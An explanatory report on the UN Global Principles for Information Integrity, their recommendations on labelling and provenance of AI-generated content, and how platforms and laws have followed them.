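# The UN Global Principles for Information Integrity and AI-generated content

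## What are the Global Principles and where did they come from?

The United Nations Global Principles for Information Integrity are non-binding recommendations on how governments, companies, news organisations and others should deal with falsehood, hatred and manipulation in public information, especially online. UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched them in New York on 24 June 2024. The document is about forty pages long and contains five principles, followed by seventy recommendations that apply them to particular audiences, from social media companies to the UN itself.

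The Global Principles have no legal force of their own. The Secretary-General heads the UN's staff and cannot make law for its member states. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, and governments negotiate and adopt even General Assembly resolutions. Guterres instead put forward the Principles after UN staff consulted governments, companies, journalists, academics and campaigners. The United Nations (2024) offered them to member states as "a resource" for the Summit of the Future, a meeting of world leaders that September. Hakkinen and Saari, who traced the process through UN reports and resolutions from 2021 to 2024, also describe it as an attempt to build a non-binding response.

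The Global Principles restate some duties that bind states independently of the document. For example, they say that any limit on free expression must have a basis in law, serve one of a few listed aims and be proportionate. That requirement comes from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most states have joined.

### From a code of conduct to a set of principles

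In 2020, on the UN's seventy-fifth anniversary, member states asked Guterres for recommendations on the challenges ahead. He responded during the COVID-19 pandemic with the United Nations' *Our Common Agenda* (2021), a report on international cooperation. In its summary, he demanded an end to the "infodemic" and called for a global code of conduct to promote "integrity in public information". In the body of the report, he wrote more cautiously that such a code "could be explored" with states, media outlets and regulators. Neither passage limited the code to the internet.

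Two years later he narrowed the idea to digital platforms, meaning any service that lets two or more users interact, including social networks, search engines and messaging apps. He set out the proposal in Policy Brief 8, the United Nations' *Information integrity on digital platforms* (2023), one of several papers he wrote to prepare member states for the Summit of the Future. When he presented it on 12 June 2023, he warned of "grave global harm" from hate and lies online, according to the United Nations' *Launch of Policy Brief on Information Integrity on Digital Platforms* (2023).

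Guterres acknowledged in the brief that people have always spread falsehoods for money and power, but he was worried about the scale of the problem and about platform algorithms that reward whatever holds attention. In a 2022 survey, 70 per cent of the UN's own peacekeepers said false information was having a moderate or worse effect on their work, and 75 per cent said it affected their safety. But Guterres was also wary of regulating platforms by law. States had adopted or considered at least seventy such laws in the previous four years, and some of those laws had silenced speech that international law protects.

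Policy Brief 8 also defines the UN's basic terms. Misinformation and disinformation are both false or misleading information, but they differ in intent. Disinformation is made or spread to deceive and, the brief adds, to inflict harm, while misinformation is shared in good faith. An invented story about a vaccine is disinformation when its author posts it, but misinformation when a worried parent believes it and passes it on. The UN concedes that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, defines disinformation differently, as false content that can cause specific harm, whatever the motive. The Global Principles use both words, and often use a vaguer phrase instead, "risks to information integrity", without defining any of the three.

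Guterres proposed nine principles for the code: commitment to information integrity, respect for human rights, support for independent media, greater transparency, more power for users, stronger research and data access, a larger overall response, stronger disincentives, and better trust and safety. Member states would be invited to implement the code nationally. An independent observatory of experts might then assess the actions of those who had committed to it.

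The consultation followed in late 2023, by which time the United Nations (2023) was describing the code as voluntary. UN information centres held meetings around the world. The Washington centre asked professors and students at American University about the proposal on 13 November, and the next day asked think tanks and civil society groups about threats to the UN's own operations. Anyone else could respond through the United Nations' *Online Consultation Form for the UN Code of Conduct*, which allowed 200 words on each of the nine principles, 200 for a new principle and 200 on implementation. The first deadline was 1 December, but a later notice on the website of GFMD, a network of media development organisations, gave 3 January 2024.

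ARTICLE 19 (2024), a London-based organisation that defends freedom of expression, sent in eight pages but declined to suggest wording, because it thought the UN should first settle basic questions, such as what the code was for, what its key terms meant, and whether a code of conduct was the right kind of instrument. It argued that private industries use codes of conduct when they want members to comply voluntarily with shared ethical standards. Treaties already oblige states to protect free expression and independent media, so "inviting" them to do so makes an obligation look optional. ARTICLE 19 suggested "guiding principles" or an "action plan" instead, with detailed measures for meeting existing duties. It also wanted human rights to be the purpose of the whole instrument, rather than one of nine principles as in the draft.

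ARTICLE 19 also worried that the draft's language of accuracy, consistency and reliability implied a uniform standard of truth. The right to free expression in international law is not limited to accurate statements. A state may restrict speech to protect, say, public health or the rights of others, but not solely because it is false. ARTICLE 19 thought governments could use a loosely worded commitment against disinformation as an excuse for censorship, and pointed out that much disinformation comes from governments themselves.

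### What changed in the final text

The published document follows much of this advice. It is a set of principles, it separates the duties of states from those of companies, and it sets out the legal tests for restricting speech. It also calls on platforms to provide interoperability (letting users of one service connect with another), which ARTICLE 19 had requested and Policy Brief 8 had not mentioned. This does not prove that ARTICLE 19 caused the changes, since many others took part. In the final text, the UN reports only that the consultations showed a demand for unifying recommendations that would apply in every region and context.

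The most visible change is that a code for digital platforms became principles for everyone. The shift is smaller than the titles suggest, because the 2023 proposal already had lines for states, news media and advertisers. The Global Principles add separate recommendations for researchers and civil society, fact-checkers, political actors, businesses outside the technology sector, and the UN. They also have a chapter on artificial intelligence, which had one clause at the end of the 2023 list.

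The nine principles of 2023 became five in 2024, mostly through mergers. Transparency joined research and data access, "stronger disincentives" became "healthy incentives", and trust and safety went into a broader principle about trust in society. The 2023 version opened with a commitment that nobody should use, support or amplify disinformation or hate speech for any reason. The 2024 document dropped this as a general rule, although the UN's press release on launch day still listed it among the proposals. The UN instead asks states to abstain from information operations that "wilfully spread disinformation or harness hate speech", and asks researchers and companies outside the technology sector not to wilfully spread or sponsor such risks. Because of the word "wilfully", a platform whose algorithm amplifies a lie by accident would not breach the 2024 wording, though it would have breached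 the 2023 wording.

The UN also dropped the separate principle of respect for human rights. It now describes human rights as a commitment at the core of all five principles, and it moved most of the specific duties into the chapter on states. It also made one of those duties stricter. In 2023 it warned against "blanket" internet shutdowns, but in 2024 it asked states to refrain from any form of shutdown or throttling (deliberately slowing connections). Global Partners Digital, in *The UN Global Principles for Information Integrity* (2024), still regretted the loss of the separate principle. The UN partly met ARTICLE 19's request, since human rights are now part of the purpose, alongside peaceful societies and a sustainable future.

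The observatory was also dropped. This is probably a bigger loss than the change of name. The code would have been voluntary anyway, but the observatory might at least have checked on its signatories.

### Two definitions of information integrity

In Policy Brief 8, the UN defined information integrity as "the accuracy, consistency and reliability of information". *Multilateral Efforts on Information Integrity* (Yadav, Wanless and Lai, 2026) explains that these three criteria come from information security. Specialists in that field used them to judge the contents of a database or closed computer system, where it is fairly clear what an accurate and consistent record would be.

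The 2024 definition is much broader. The UN now describes an information ecosystem "where freedom of expression is fully enjoyed" and where everyone can find accurate, reliable information, free from discrimination or hatred, in an open, inclusive, safe and secure environment. It adds that information integrity requires a pluralistic information space. The definition no longer mentions consistency, which makes sense if the aim is a space with many voices.

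The 2023 definition of integrity describes a quality of information, while the 2024 definition describes a condition of the surroundings in which people speak, search and listen. If a government blocked every website that carried a false rumour, along with many that did not, the average accuracy of what its citizens read might well rise. That could count as a gain in integrity under the 2023 definition taken alone, but it is a failure under the 2024 definition because people can no longer speak freely or choose among sources. Integrity is harder to measure under the wider definition, and Yadav and colleagues prefer the older one for its clarity.

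### The five principles

**Societal trust and resilience.** The UN defines trust as people's confidence in the sources of their information, including official ones, and in the channels that carry it. It defines resilience as a society's ability to handle disruption and manipulation. Governments and others threaten both when they exploit the information ecosystem for strategic, political or financial gain, and generative AI has lowered the cost of doing so. The UN says companies should enforce their safety rules consistently in every language and country. It also holds that people withstand manipulation better when they have varied sources and feel included, economically secure and politically empowered.

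The principle of **healthy incentives** addresses the business model of the large platforms. They track what users do, feed the data to algorithms that favour whatever gets a reaction, and sell the resulting attention to advertisers. Polarising and emotional messages get the most reaction, so disinformation can be profitable. Ad tech, the automated chain of companies that places advertisements, is so opaque that a brand may fund such material without knowing it. The UN would like business models that don't rely on behavioural tracking, but it admits that technology companies are unlikely to give up their current models readily. It sees more practical hope in advertisers, who can demand to see where their money goes and have a commercial reason to do so.

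**Public empowerment.** Most people have little say over how companies use their personal data or what an algorithm shows them, and they cannot easily find out how it chooses. The UN wants platforms to give users more control, a way to comment on safety and privacy policies, and the freedom to combine services from different providers. It also calls for training in media and digital literacy. A third of the world's people were still offline in 2024, and the UN is concerned that new users will lack the skills to use the internet safely.

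**Independent, free and pluralistic media.** Advertising money has moved from newspapers and broadcasters to large technology companies, and corporate interests have gained more control over the remaining outlets. Journalists face harassment and violence, which lead some to censor themselves. The UN calls for stronger protection of reporters and urgent support for public interest journalism, including sustained development aid delivered through local organisations. It also notes that outlets with weak editorial standards can spread and amplify falsehoods.

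**Transparency and research.** A handful of companies hold most of the data that would show how information spreads, and outsiders see little of it. Disclosure rules depend largely on the few countries where those companies have their headquarters, so decisions there determine what researchers elsewhere can learn. The least-researched places tend to remain so. The UN calls for giving a wide range of researchers access to data, under conditions that protect users' privacy, and for protecting academics, journalists and civil society groups who do this work from harassment.

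### How the document is built

The first part of the document sets out the five principles and contains few instructions. Most of the instructions are in the second part, "Calls to Action", which addresses each audience in turn. Of the 70 recommendations, 22 are for technology companies and 12 are for states, and no other audience receives more than 7. The UN says the list ranges from the legal obligations of states to best practices for media and civil society, so binding duties and non-binding advice can appear in the same format.

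The last seven recommendations are promises by the UN, which applies the Global Principles to itself and its international civil servants. None of these promises has a date or a budget. The UN says it will set up a central unit in the Secretariat, its administrative arm, to work on information risks that affect UN mandates and priorities. Guterres had already announced a "dedicated capacity" of this kind in Policy Brief 8. The UN also promises a multilingual online hub for shared research and guidance, and support for regional and national action plans that governments, companies and civil society would write together. The remaining promises cover training for member states, advocacy for the Global Principles, better communications and more work on the subject across UN programmes.

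On the closing page, the UN asks everyone else to adopt the Global Principles publicly, form coalitions across sectors, and write action plans. In the United Nations' *Remarks to Launch the Global Principles for Information Integrity* (2024), Guterres called the document "a starting point for solutions". The text sets no deadline for the next step and contains no request to report back to the UN.

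## What do they ask for on AI-generated content, and of whom?

The UN Global Principles warn that generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request, can create risks to information "at scale and with minimal costs". Its output can be believable, emotionally powerful and hard to detect, and can spread quickly.

The UN also expects this material to deepen distrust, which can happen even when nobody falls for a fake. Once people know any video might be synthetic, a politician filmed taking a bribe can say the recording is AI-made. *Content Credentials* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, calls this abuse of general distrust the "liar's dividend". A remedy therefore has to help people recognise genuine material as well as fakes.

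Fifteen of the 70 recommendations deal with AI. Six are for what the UN calls AI actors, four for technology companies, three for states and two for news media. The lists for other audiences do not mention AI, and neither do the UN's own seven promises. In the United Nations text of his launch speech, Guterres made separate demands of technology companies, advertisers and public relations firms, the media, and governments, but not of AI developers.

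### Technology companies

The UN asks technology companies, mainly the large platforms, to apply their safety and privacy policies consistently to human and AI-generated media. For example, a platform that bans invented quotations attributed to election candidates should remove one whether a person typed it or a cloned voice spoke it. Unlike most of the other AI provisions, this one gives more weight to the harm content causes than to how it was made.

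Under the Principles, platforms should also clearly label "AI-generated or -mediated content" and record the same fact in the metadata, the descriptive data stored with a file. The UN doesn't specify the label's wording or position. It says labelling should "strengthen rather than undermine" trust in information more broadly, so the drafters probably knew that labels could backfire.

The requests on advertising are more detailed. Platforms should tell users about any use of AI in an advertisement, who the advertiser is and what targeting it chose. They should label all political advertising, indicate any AI content in it, and explain who paid, how much, and why a particular person is seeing it. They should also keep a searchable library of advertisements that shows the buyer, the spending and the target audience. The general labelling request already covers AI content in advertisements, but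 under these requests a voter would see the AI notice next to the name of whoever paid.

The Global Principles say researchers should get data on the implications of AI, among many other subjects, at minimal cost and in machine-readable form. Elsewhere in the document, the UN admits that AI's full impact is still unknown. With this data, a researcher could compare how widely labelled and unlabelled AI videos spread, or check whether moderators remove them as often in Swahili as in English.

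### AI actors

An AI actor is anyone in government, business or the public sector who takes part in at least one stage of an AI system's life cycle. A company such as Google, which builds models and runs a video platform, falls under both this list and the one for technology companies.

The Principles ask AI actors to train their systems on "reliable, inclusive information sources" for subjects critical to public well-being, and to reduce racial, gender and other bias from the training data. The UN does not say who decides which sources are reliable. Which sources are reliable is fairly clear for vaccine safety, but in a disputed election people may be arguing about exactly that. The Principles also ask AI actors to tell the public when an advance in AI may endanger information integrity, through malicious use or reliance on AI without human oversight.

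The UN wants independent audits of AI models, with publicly available results and a legal and technical "safe harbour" for the researchers who carry them out. For example, a researcher who tries to make a chatbot give false voting instructions may break the company's terms of use. A legal safe harbour protects her from being sued and a technical one keeps her account open, provided that she respects safeguards such as the company's rules for reporting flaws. The UN also wants companies to publish data on risks such as discrimination and "hallucinations", which are invented statements that look factual, and to describe what they are doing about them. It sets no common test for hallucinations, so companies that choose their own tests may publish figures that can't be compared.

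The Principles ask AI actors to pay fairly for the intellectual property they use in training, including original journalism. This does not cover search engines that summarise news articles in their answers, a problem that has grown since. A newspaper may lose a visit, and the advertising revenue that comes with it, whether or not its article was ever training data. UN communications staff addressed this almost two years later in *Advertising, Artificial Intelligence and the Global Information Crisis* (2026), a UN brief written with the Conscious Advertising Network, a British-based industry group. They point out that for most AI summaries, neither the publishers nor the creators of the source pages are paid.

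The other three requests concern the public more directly. AI actors should develop ways to show provenance, in "visible and invisible forms" such as labels, watermarks and certificates of authenticity, and should help to standardise labels that users can understand. They should also pay for public education about how AI models work, and let people report wrong provenance information. For example, a photographer could object if her genuine picture carried an AI label.

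### News media, advertisers and states

Under the Principles, news organisations should adopt policies on the ethical use of AI and label the AI material they publish or broadcast, with matching metadata. They should also mark AI-generated advertisements and advertorials, which are advertisements in the style of news articles.

The UN makes six recommendations to advertisers, mostly about where their money goes, and none of them mentions AI. It wants advertisers to favour outlets that support reliable information, demand detailed records of where their advertisements appeared, and share data on campaigns with researchers. They should also require ad tech companies to open their supply chains to scrutiny, commission independent audits of the businesses that supply advertising space, use industry standards, and share lessons with each other and with civil society. A platform or newspaper that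 carries an advertisement with a synthetic actor should disclose that the actor is synthetic, but the agency that made the advertisement is not asked to.

The United Nations partly fills this gap in its 2026 brief. It tells advertisers to require full disclosure of AI-generated output that earns advertising money, including who or what made it and whether anyone altered it. It also tells them to support labelling standards that name the AI model and the party responsible.

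The Global Principles ask states to fund training and public education on AI, and to support independent research into its effects. They also call for help to poorer countries to prevent an "AI divide", in which some countries would lack the means to use AI or handle its risks. The UN does not ask states to pass a labelling law, probably because Guterres is wary of laws that governments can use against legitimate speech, a concern already clear in Policy Brief 8. States can still pass one if it respects human rights law, and the 2026 brief recommends that policymakers establish disclosure and machine-readable labelling standards for AI media. A government that runs an AI system is also an AI actor under the 2024 text, so a ministry that operates its own video generator should mark the output.

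### How labels, metadata and watermarks work

**A visible label** is a notice that people can see or hear. A platform may display it beside a post, but the label is lost when someone downloads the video and uploads it elsewhere. A generator may print it on the picture, where an editor can crop it out or paint over it. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), warns that even novices can remove visible marks. People can also put a forged AI label on genuine footage.

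**Provenance metadata** is stored inside the file. Anyone can edit ordinary metadata, such as the date on a photograph, so technology and media companies have developed a signed version through the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Microsoft co-founded. The software that makes or edits a video writes a record of what it did. It adds a hash, a short code calculated from the file's exact contents, and signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. A viewer's software can later check the signature and recalculate the hash. If someone has changed the video or the record, the check fails.

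But a check works only if the file still has its provenance record. Many programs drop metadata when they save a file, and a screenshot creates a new file without the record. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The three pillars of provenance that make up durable Content Credentials*, from an industry group that promotes the standard, describes signed metadata as secure but "easily stripped". A valid signature identifies who made the claims about a video's origin, but it doesn't prove the video is true, and viewers still have to decide whether to trust the signer. The NSA compares the record to a nutrition label and cautions against distrusting media just because it has no record, since people may withhold the information to protect their privacy.

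An invisible watermark is a set of small changes to an image or sound that a person is unlikely to notice but a decoder can read. It often carries only an identification number, which software can use to find the full signed record in a database. A robust watermark can survive some editing, so it can reconnect a video with its record after that record has been stripped from the file. But Young and colleagues cite methods that remove watermarks almost perfectly with little damage to the picture or sound. Giving everyone a decoder makes attacks easier, because an attacker can keep altering a file until the decoder no longer detects the watermark. Someone can also copy a watermark from an AI image onto a real one. Watermarks are weaker still in text, where paraphrasing can destroy them.

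The Microsoft team also considered fingerprints, codes that change little when someone makes minor edits to a file, so that software can match a copy to a stored original. They worked through 60 combinations of results from signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints, and only 20 gave high confidence about a file's origin. In all 20, the software either found an intact signed record in the file or used a watermark to recover a record that matched the file exactly. This supports the UN's preference for using visible and invisible methods together. But the UN does not ask anyone to link a watermark to a signed record, or expressly ask platforms to preserve the metadata in uploaded files.

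### An AI-made election advertisement

Suppose a candidate called Adams hires a consultant to attack his rival, Baker. The consultant uses an AI generator to make a video of Baker promising to close the town's hospital, a promise she has never made.

The company behind the generator is an AI actor, so under the Global Principles it should have assessed the risk of this kind of misuse and told the public about it. It should also mark the video. Suppose it does this with a small label in one corner, signed metadata and a watermark. The UN does not specifically ask the company to refuse to make the video, even though it shows a real politician saying something they never said.

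The consultant crops out the label and saves the video in a program that discards the metadata. The UN tells political actors to be open about who funds their advertisements and how they use data to target voters, and not to undermine information integrity. It does not ask them to disclose their use of AI or to leave labels and metadata in place. The consultant may also be an AI actor, and so have to consider provenance, depending on what counts as a stage in the AI life cycle. The introduction to the AI chapter mentions design, development, deployment and decommissioning, while the first recommendation adds "use".

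Adams's campaign then buys space on a social media platform. The platform should label the advertisement as political and AI-generated, show who paid for it and why each viewer is seeing it, and add it to the public library of advertisements. It can add the AI label only if it knows that AI made the video. To find out, it might check for the watermark, if it has the right decoder, or ask the campaign. The UN leaves the method to the platform. Even if the platform doesn't detect the AI, it should take measures against disinformation around elections, and it could act against the advertisement because the promise is false. A local newspaper that runs the advertisement on its website should mark it as paid and AI-generated, but it has the same difficulty finding out whether AI made the video.

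A voter who sees the platform's labels learns that AI made the video and that Adams paid for it. She can complain to the platform, or alert the generator's developer if the provenance information is wrong. But if she records her screen and sends the clip to her family, the platform's labels may not go with it. Her relatives would then see what looks like ordinary footage of Baker. The watermark may survive, but they would need software to read it.

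The Principles ask states to protect voters' access to accurate information and to teach people about AI. The weakest point is the consultant, who has the strongest motive to remove the marks from AI-generated content and no clear instruction to keep them.

### How much AI is enough?

The UN does not say how much AI involvement makes content "AI-mediated". A phone may use AI to sharpen a photograph without the owner noticing, and a journalist may use it to remove traffic noise from an interview. Read literally, the labelling recommendation applies equally to both and to a wholly invented video of a massacre. Young and colleagues describe a widely acknowledged need to separate minor touch-ups from material changes, such as removing a person or swapping a face, but say this is hard in practice. They suggest showing users which part of an image changed, with a thumbnail of the original if possible.

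Without that detail, an accurate label can mislead. The Microsoft team describe an attacker who uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit to a genuine photograph. The tool correctly records that AI modified the picture, but a platform that shortens this to "AI-modified" casts doubt on the whole scene. If the photograph shows police beating a protester, the police can use the label to dismiss it.

The UN's warning about AI concerns content "purporting to be real or original", but the labelling recommendations omit that condition. A cartoon dragon and a fake evacuation order therefore get the same label. This breadth is defensible because a platform can label both without judging anyone's intent, and governments get less of an excuse to rule on what is true. But labelling everything gives viewers little help in deciding what to distrust. Because the UN wants labels to strengthen trust, a platform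 could say it was following the Global Principles whether it labelled every edit or left trivial ones unmarked.

Labels also help little with chatbots. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine normally knows that AI wrote the answer and needs to know whether it is right. The Global Principles never use the word "chatbot", but their requests on training sources, hallucinations, overreliance and public education are relevant to this problem. They do not ask developers to make chatbots cite their sources, and their specific request for user reports covers wrong provenance information but not wrong answers.

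In its 2026 brief, the United Nations explicitly discusses chatbots and AI search summaries. It asks advertisers to require disclosure of whether payment influenced an AI answer, and policymakers to require searchable libraries of advertisements on AI services. These measures would help expose paid influence, but not errors unrelated to payment.

### The missing word "deepfake"

Ten days after the launch, Knowles (2024), in *UN releases global principles to tackle misinformation online*, reported criticism from two employees of Sumsub, a company that sells identity checks. Pavel Goldman-Kalaydin, its head of AI, called the Global Principles "a great first step" but said they failed to mention deepfakes, realistic AI imitations of real people or events. Natalia Fritzen found the requirements vague and said deepfakes had increased by 245 per cent in a year. Sumsub has a commercial interest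 in the subject, but the word "deepfake" is indeed absent from the final text, even though the UN had named "video deepfakes" among its urgent concerns in Policy Brief 8.

The omission matters less for labelling than the complaint suggests, because deepfakes are covered by the requests for labels, metadata and provenance on AI-generated content. The request to enforce the same policies on human and AI media also applies to them. Fritzen proposed watermarks, which the UN already recommends, though she doubted their accuracy and robustness. She also wanted companies to remove malicious material from training data and block user requests that violate human rights or the companies' own terms. The Global Principles contain neither of these specific measures, and blocking might have prevented the video of Baker from being made.

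Naming deepfakes would also have drawn attention to the most deceptive material. The EU's AI Act does this by requiring clear labelling of deepfakes in particular from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

Labelling a pornographic video as AI-generated does little for a woman whose face someone has put into it, since viewers can know that it is fake and still humiliate her. The UN asks platforms to address gender-based violence that technology enables and to accept complaints from people who do not use their services, so she could seek the video's removal without an account. It does not ask AI developers to obtain a person's consent before their systems imitate that person.

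## Are the AI recommendations being followed, and do they work?

Some of what the UN asked for on AI-generated content is now common practice, and some of it is law, but this does not show that the Global Principles were the cause. In February 2024, Meta promised to label realistic AI images, and LinkedIn made a similar pledge that May, according to Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception. The UN did not launch the Principles until June. Companies, lawmakers and the UN were all reacting to the same technology, so a platform that labels AI videos today might well have done so without the UN's advice.

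### What platforms promise

Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, compared the published rules of 40 popular social media services, from Facebook and TikTok to art sites and programmers' forums. Between April and June 2025, they used software to collect 2,518 web pages that mentioned AI, then sorted the passages on AI-generated content by the kind of rule in each. They found that 27 of the services had explicit rules on such content.

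The most widely met request is that platforms hold human and AI-generated media to the same standards. Of the 40 platforms, 25 say their existing bans on impersonation, hate, scams and the like extend to AI content. The other 15 do not mention AI in those rules, though the rules still apply to it.

Labelling is less common. Eighteen of the 40 platforms have a policy on disclosing or labelling AI content, and only nine of the 40 define AI-generated content. Fourteen have disclosure rules for users, though two of those only encourage disclosure, and 13 say they add labels automatically. The UN left open how much AI use should require a label, and each platform has decided for itself. Pixabay, an image library, requires disclosure of all AI content, while YouTube exempts anything clearly unrealistic. Pixiv, an art site, requires a label only when AI did all or most of the work. A cartoon dragon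 made entirely by AI would therefore need a label on Pixabay and Pixiv but not on YouTube.

Labels can also be easy to miss. YouTube puts most of its labels in the expanded description, which viewers have to open, and reserves more prominent ones for subjects such as elections and health. Five platforms threaten to penalize users who repeatedly fail to disclose AI-generated content.

These policies are weakest on correcting mistaken labels. Gao and colleagues found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let users appeal against a mistaken AI label, such as one on a genuine picture. TikTok and YouTube tell users they cannot remove an automatic label, and the researchers found no way to appeal one on either platform.

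Google funded the study and employs one of its co-authors, which is a reason for some caution because the sample includes Google's YouTube. But the team published its dataset, so others can check the coding. The study's bigger limitation is that it covers what platforms said in mid-2025, which may differ from what they do.

### What platforms do

Gao and colleagues cite an audit of whether platforms label AI-generated content, which Indicator published in October 2025. Indicator spent three weeks posting AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of the 516 posts, or about 33 per cent. Pinterest did best, at 55 per cent. TikTok labelled videos made with its own AI tool but no others.

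Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. This is hard to excuse, because each company controls both the software that could mark the file and the platform that could read the mark. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead work on the C2PA standard for signed metadata, told Indicator that some platforms use provenance data only internally, which may partly explain the missing labels. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the results and said that labelling would improve.

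Labelling had improved somewhat by March 2026, when Indicator repeated its audit with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images and was the one platform that had not improved. The test files differed between the audits, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

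In the second audit, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything that came from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC (2026), a technical standards body for the news industry. Labelling can evidently work when the generator marks its output and the platform checks for the mark. Meta, however, did not seem to be attaching C2PA records to material from its meta.ai service, although it sits on the standard's steering committee. The device used to upload a file also affected the result.

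These were fairly easy tests, since all the material in the second audit came from large companies that have promised to help identify AI content. Someone who wants to deceive can choose a generator that adds no marks, and even specialists struggle to identify what it produces. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) examined 112 articles from Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, about false or misleading content that may have involved AI. Full Fact was unequivocal about AI's role in only 33 cases and called it almost certain, or close to that, in 13 more. In the rest it was less sure or did not directly assess AI's role. A platform that labelled only what it could prove would leave much of this material unmarked.

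### Labelling laws

The UN's 2024 Global Principles did not ask states to require labels, but some states now do. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, a National University of Singapore survey (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026), counted 409 laws, drafts, voluntary codes and policy reports on harmful online information between 1995 and 2025. Governments and international bodies produced 11 new ones in 2016, 46 in 2023, 67 in 2024 and 71 in 2025. The rise was well under way before the UN published the Principles, and China already had rules on synthetic media in 2023.

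Most of this activity has little to do with labels. Of the 409 instruments, 59 per cent provide for imprisonment and about a quarter let an official body decide what is true, the kind of power that worried free-expression groups during the UN's consultation. Only about 4 per cent of the 271 binding laws, or roughly eleven, contain rules on provenance, and almost all of these date from after 2023. That figure includes some laws about verifying users' identities, but it also understates the reach of labelling laws, because one EU law covers 27 countries and the survey leaves out state laws such as California's.

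Labelling laws may also be safer from legal challenge because they don't let the authorities rule on what is true. Abbas and colleagues report that courts in India and Mongolia recently struck down measures that gave the authorities this power. But the survey team doubt that disclosure directly reduces the spread of false information. They see more promise in using provenance to establish who is responsible when synthetic content does harm.

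The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generators to mark their output so that machines can detect it, and requires those who use the generators to label deepfakes and certain AI-written text. These rules began to apply on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave generators already on the market until 2 December to comply with the marking requirement. That requirement has applied to older systems for only a few days, which is too short to judge its effect. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

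Companies can show that they comply with the law by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories as of 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. TikTok, Midjourney and the company behind the chatbot Grok were not on the list, but the law still applies to them in the EU.

The July amendments also go well beyond the Global Principles on sexual deepfakes. Since 2 December the EU has banned the sale of AI systems intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers general-purpose generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Unlike a label, the ban may stop people from making such images.

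China's labelling rules are broader than the EU's. Its 2025 measures cover AI-generated text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, and require service providers to use visible labels, metadata labels, or both. Penalties for breaking the rules come from other Chinese laws. When Gao and colleagues reviewed the law, China was the only country with a nationwide requirement to label every kind of AI content that circulates publicly online. In March 2026, Indicator also listed India, South Korea and Vietnam among the places where labelling rules had been approved or were about to take effect.

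California's AI Transparency Act, in force since 2 August, requires AI providers with at least a million users to offer a public tool for checking whether their own system made or edited a piece of content. This could help someone who receives a suspicious clip that has lost its label, such as the relatives in the example of the fake election advertisement. Ten days later, Indicator reported on thirteen large providers it had examined with the human rights organisation WITNESS. Seven did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Of the six that did, only one had a detector that recognised every test image from the company's own generator. Since each tool covers one company's products, a person who doesn't know where a clip came from may have to try several.

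### Do labels change what people believe?

The UN wants labels to strengthen trust in information. Experiments suggest that labels affect people's judgement, but often in ways unrelated to accuracy.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment on a large, nationally representative sample of British adults. The researchers varied whether a text carried an AI label and whether it presented one side of an issue or both. People rated the labelled text as less accurate, and presenting both sides made no statistically significant difference to this effect. The label had limited effects on people's wider attitudes. Lower perceived accuracy is welcome if the text is false, but a label would also make a correct vaccination notice seem less accurate if a health agency used AI to draft it.

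The penalty appears in other settings too. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants. Disclosing the use of AI lowered trust because people saw the work as less legitimate, even when they already suspected AI. In a separate experiment, 565 people rated identical paintings as less beautiful and less meaningful when they thought a machine had made them.

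Video makers whose income depends on views may earn less if they disclose their use of AI. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of labelling under EU law, cites recent research in which engagement fell for labelled posts. A rule that relies on users to disclose therefore works against their interests unless the platform can catch those who don't, and the audits suggest that it often can't.

Labels may also affect how people judge unlabelled posts. When only some items carry a warning, people tend to find the rest more credible, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. The literature review in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. That finding comes from credibility warnings on disputed content, but *Drowning in AI Slop* cites studies of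 AI labels in which people became more likely to believe misleading AI content that had no label.

If YouTube labels about half of the AI videos it receives, viewers learn that it labels such videos and may take a missing label as a sign that a video is real. The unlabelled half could then deceive more people than it would on a platform with no labels. It is unclear how often this happens on a real feed, since people scroll quickly and may not notice labels.

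Mixed feeds also matter for the trust penalty. The *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence* review describes an earlier experiment in which researchers showed people identical Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans, and attributed some to AI. Trust fell only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Social media feeds also mix human and AI content. Because experiments like this use only human-made material, they isolate the effect of the words "made by AI" and cannot show whether labels help people tell real from fake.

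*Drowning in AI Slop* also cites several studies in which labels informed users and helped to counter misinformation, and others in which people said they wanted all AI content labelled. A label's wording, position and appearance affect how people interpret it, so better designs may work better. But a label that lowers belief in true and false material alike improves people's judgement overall only if much of the labelled material is misleading. That is more likely when platforms label realistic fakes than when they label every use of AI.

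### Audits and researcher access

The UN asked for independent audits and wider access to data, and the clearest progress on these requests is in regulators' powers. The EU's July amendments allow its AI Office to order companies under its supervision to provide access to their AI systems and explain how they work. The office may also appoint independent experts and auditors. If it finds that a company broke the rules, it must publish the main content of the finding, including the penalty but excluding confidential information.

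This is narrower than what the UN proposed. The auditors assist the regulator, which decides what to investigate, and the amendments do not require it to publish the auditors' full reports. These powers also do not give outside researchers the safe harbour the UN wanted.

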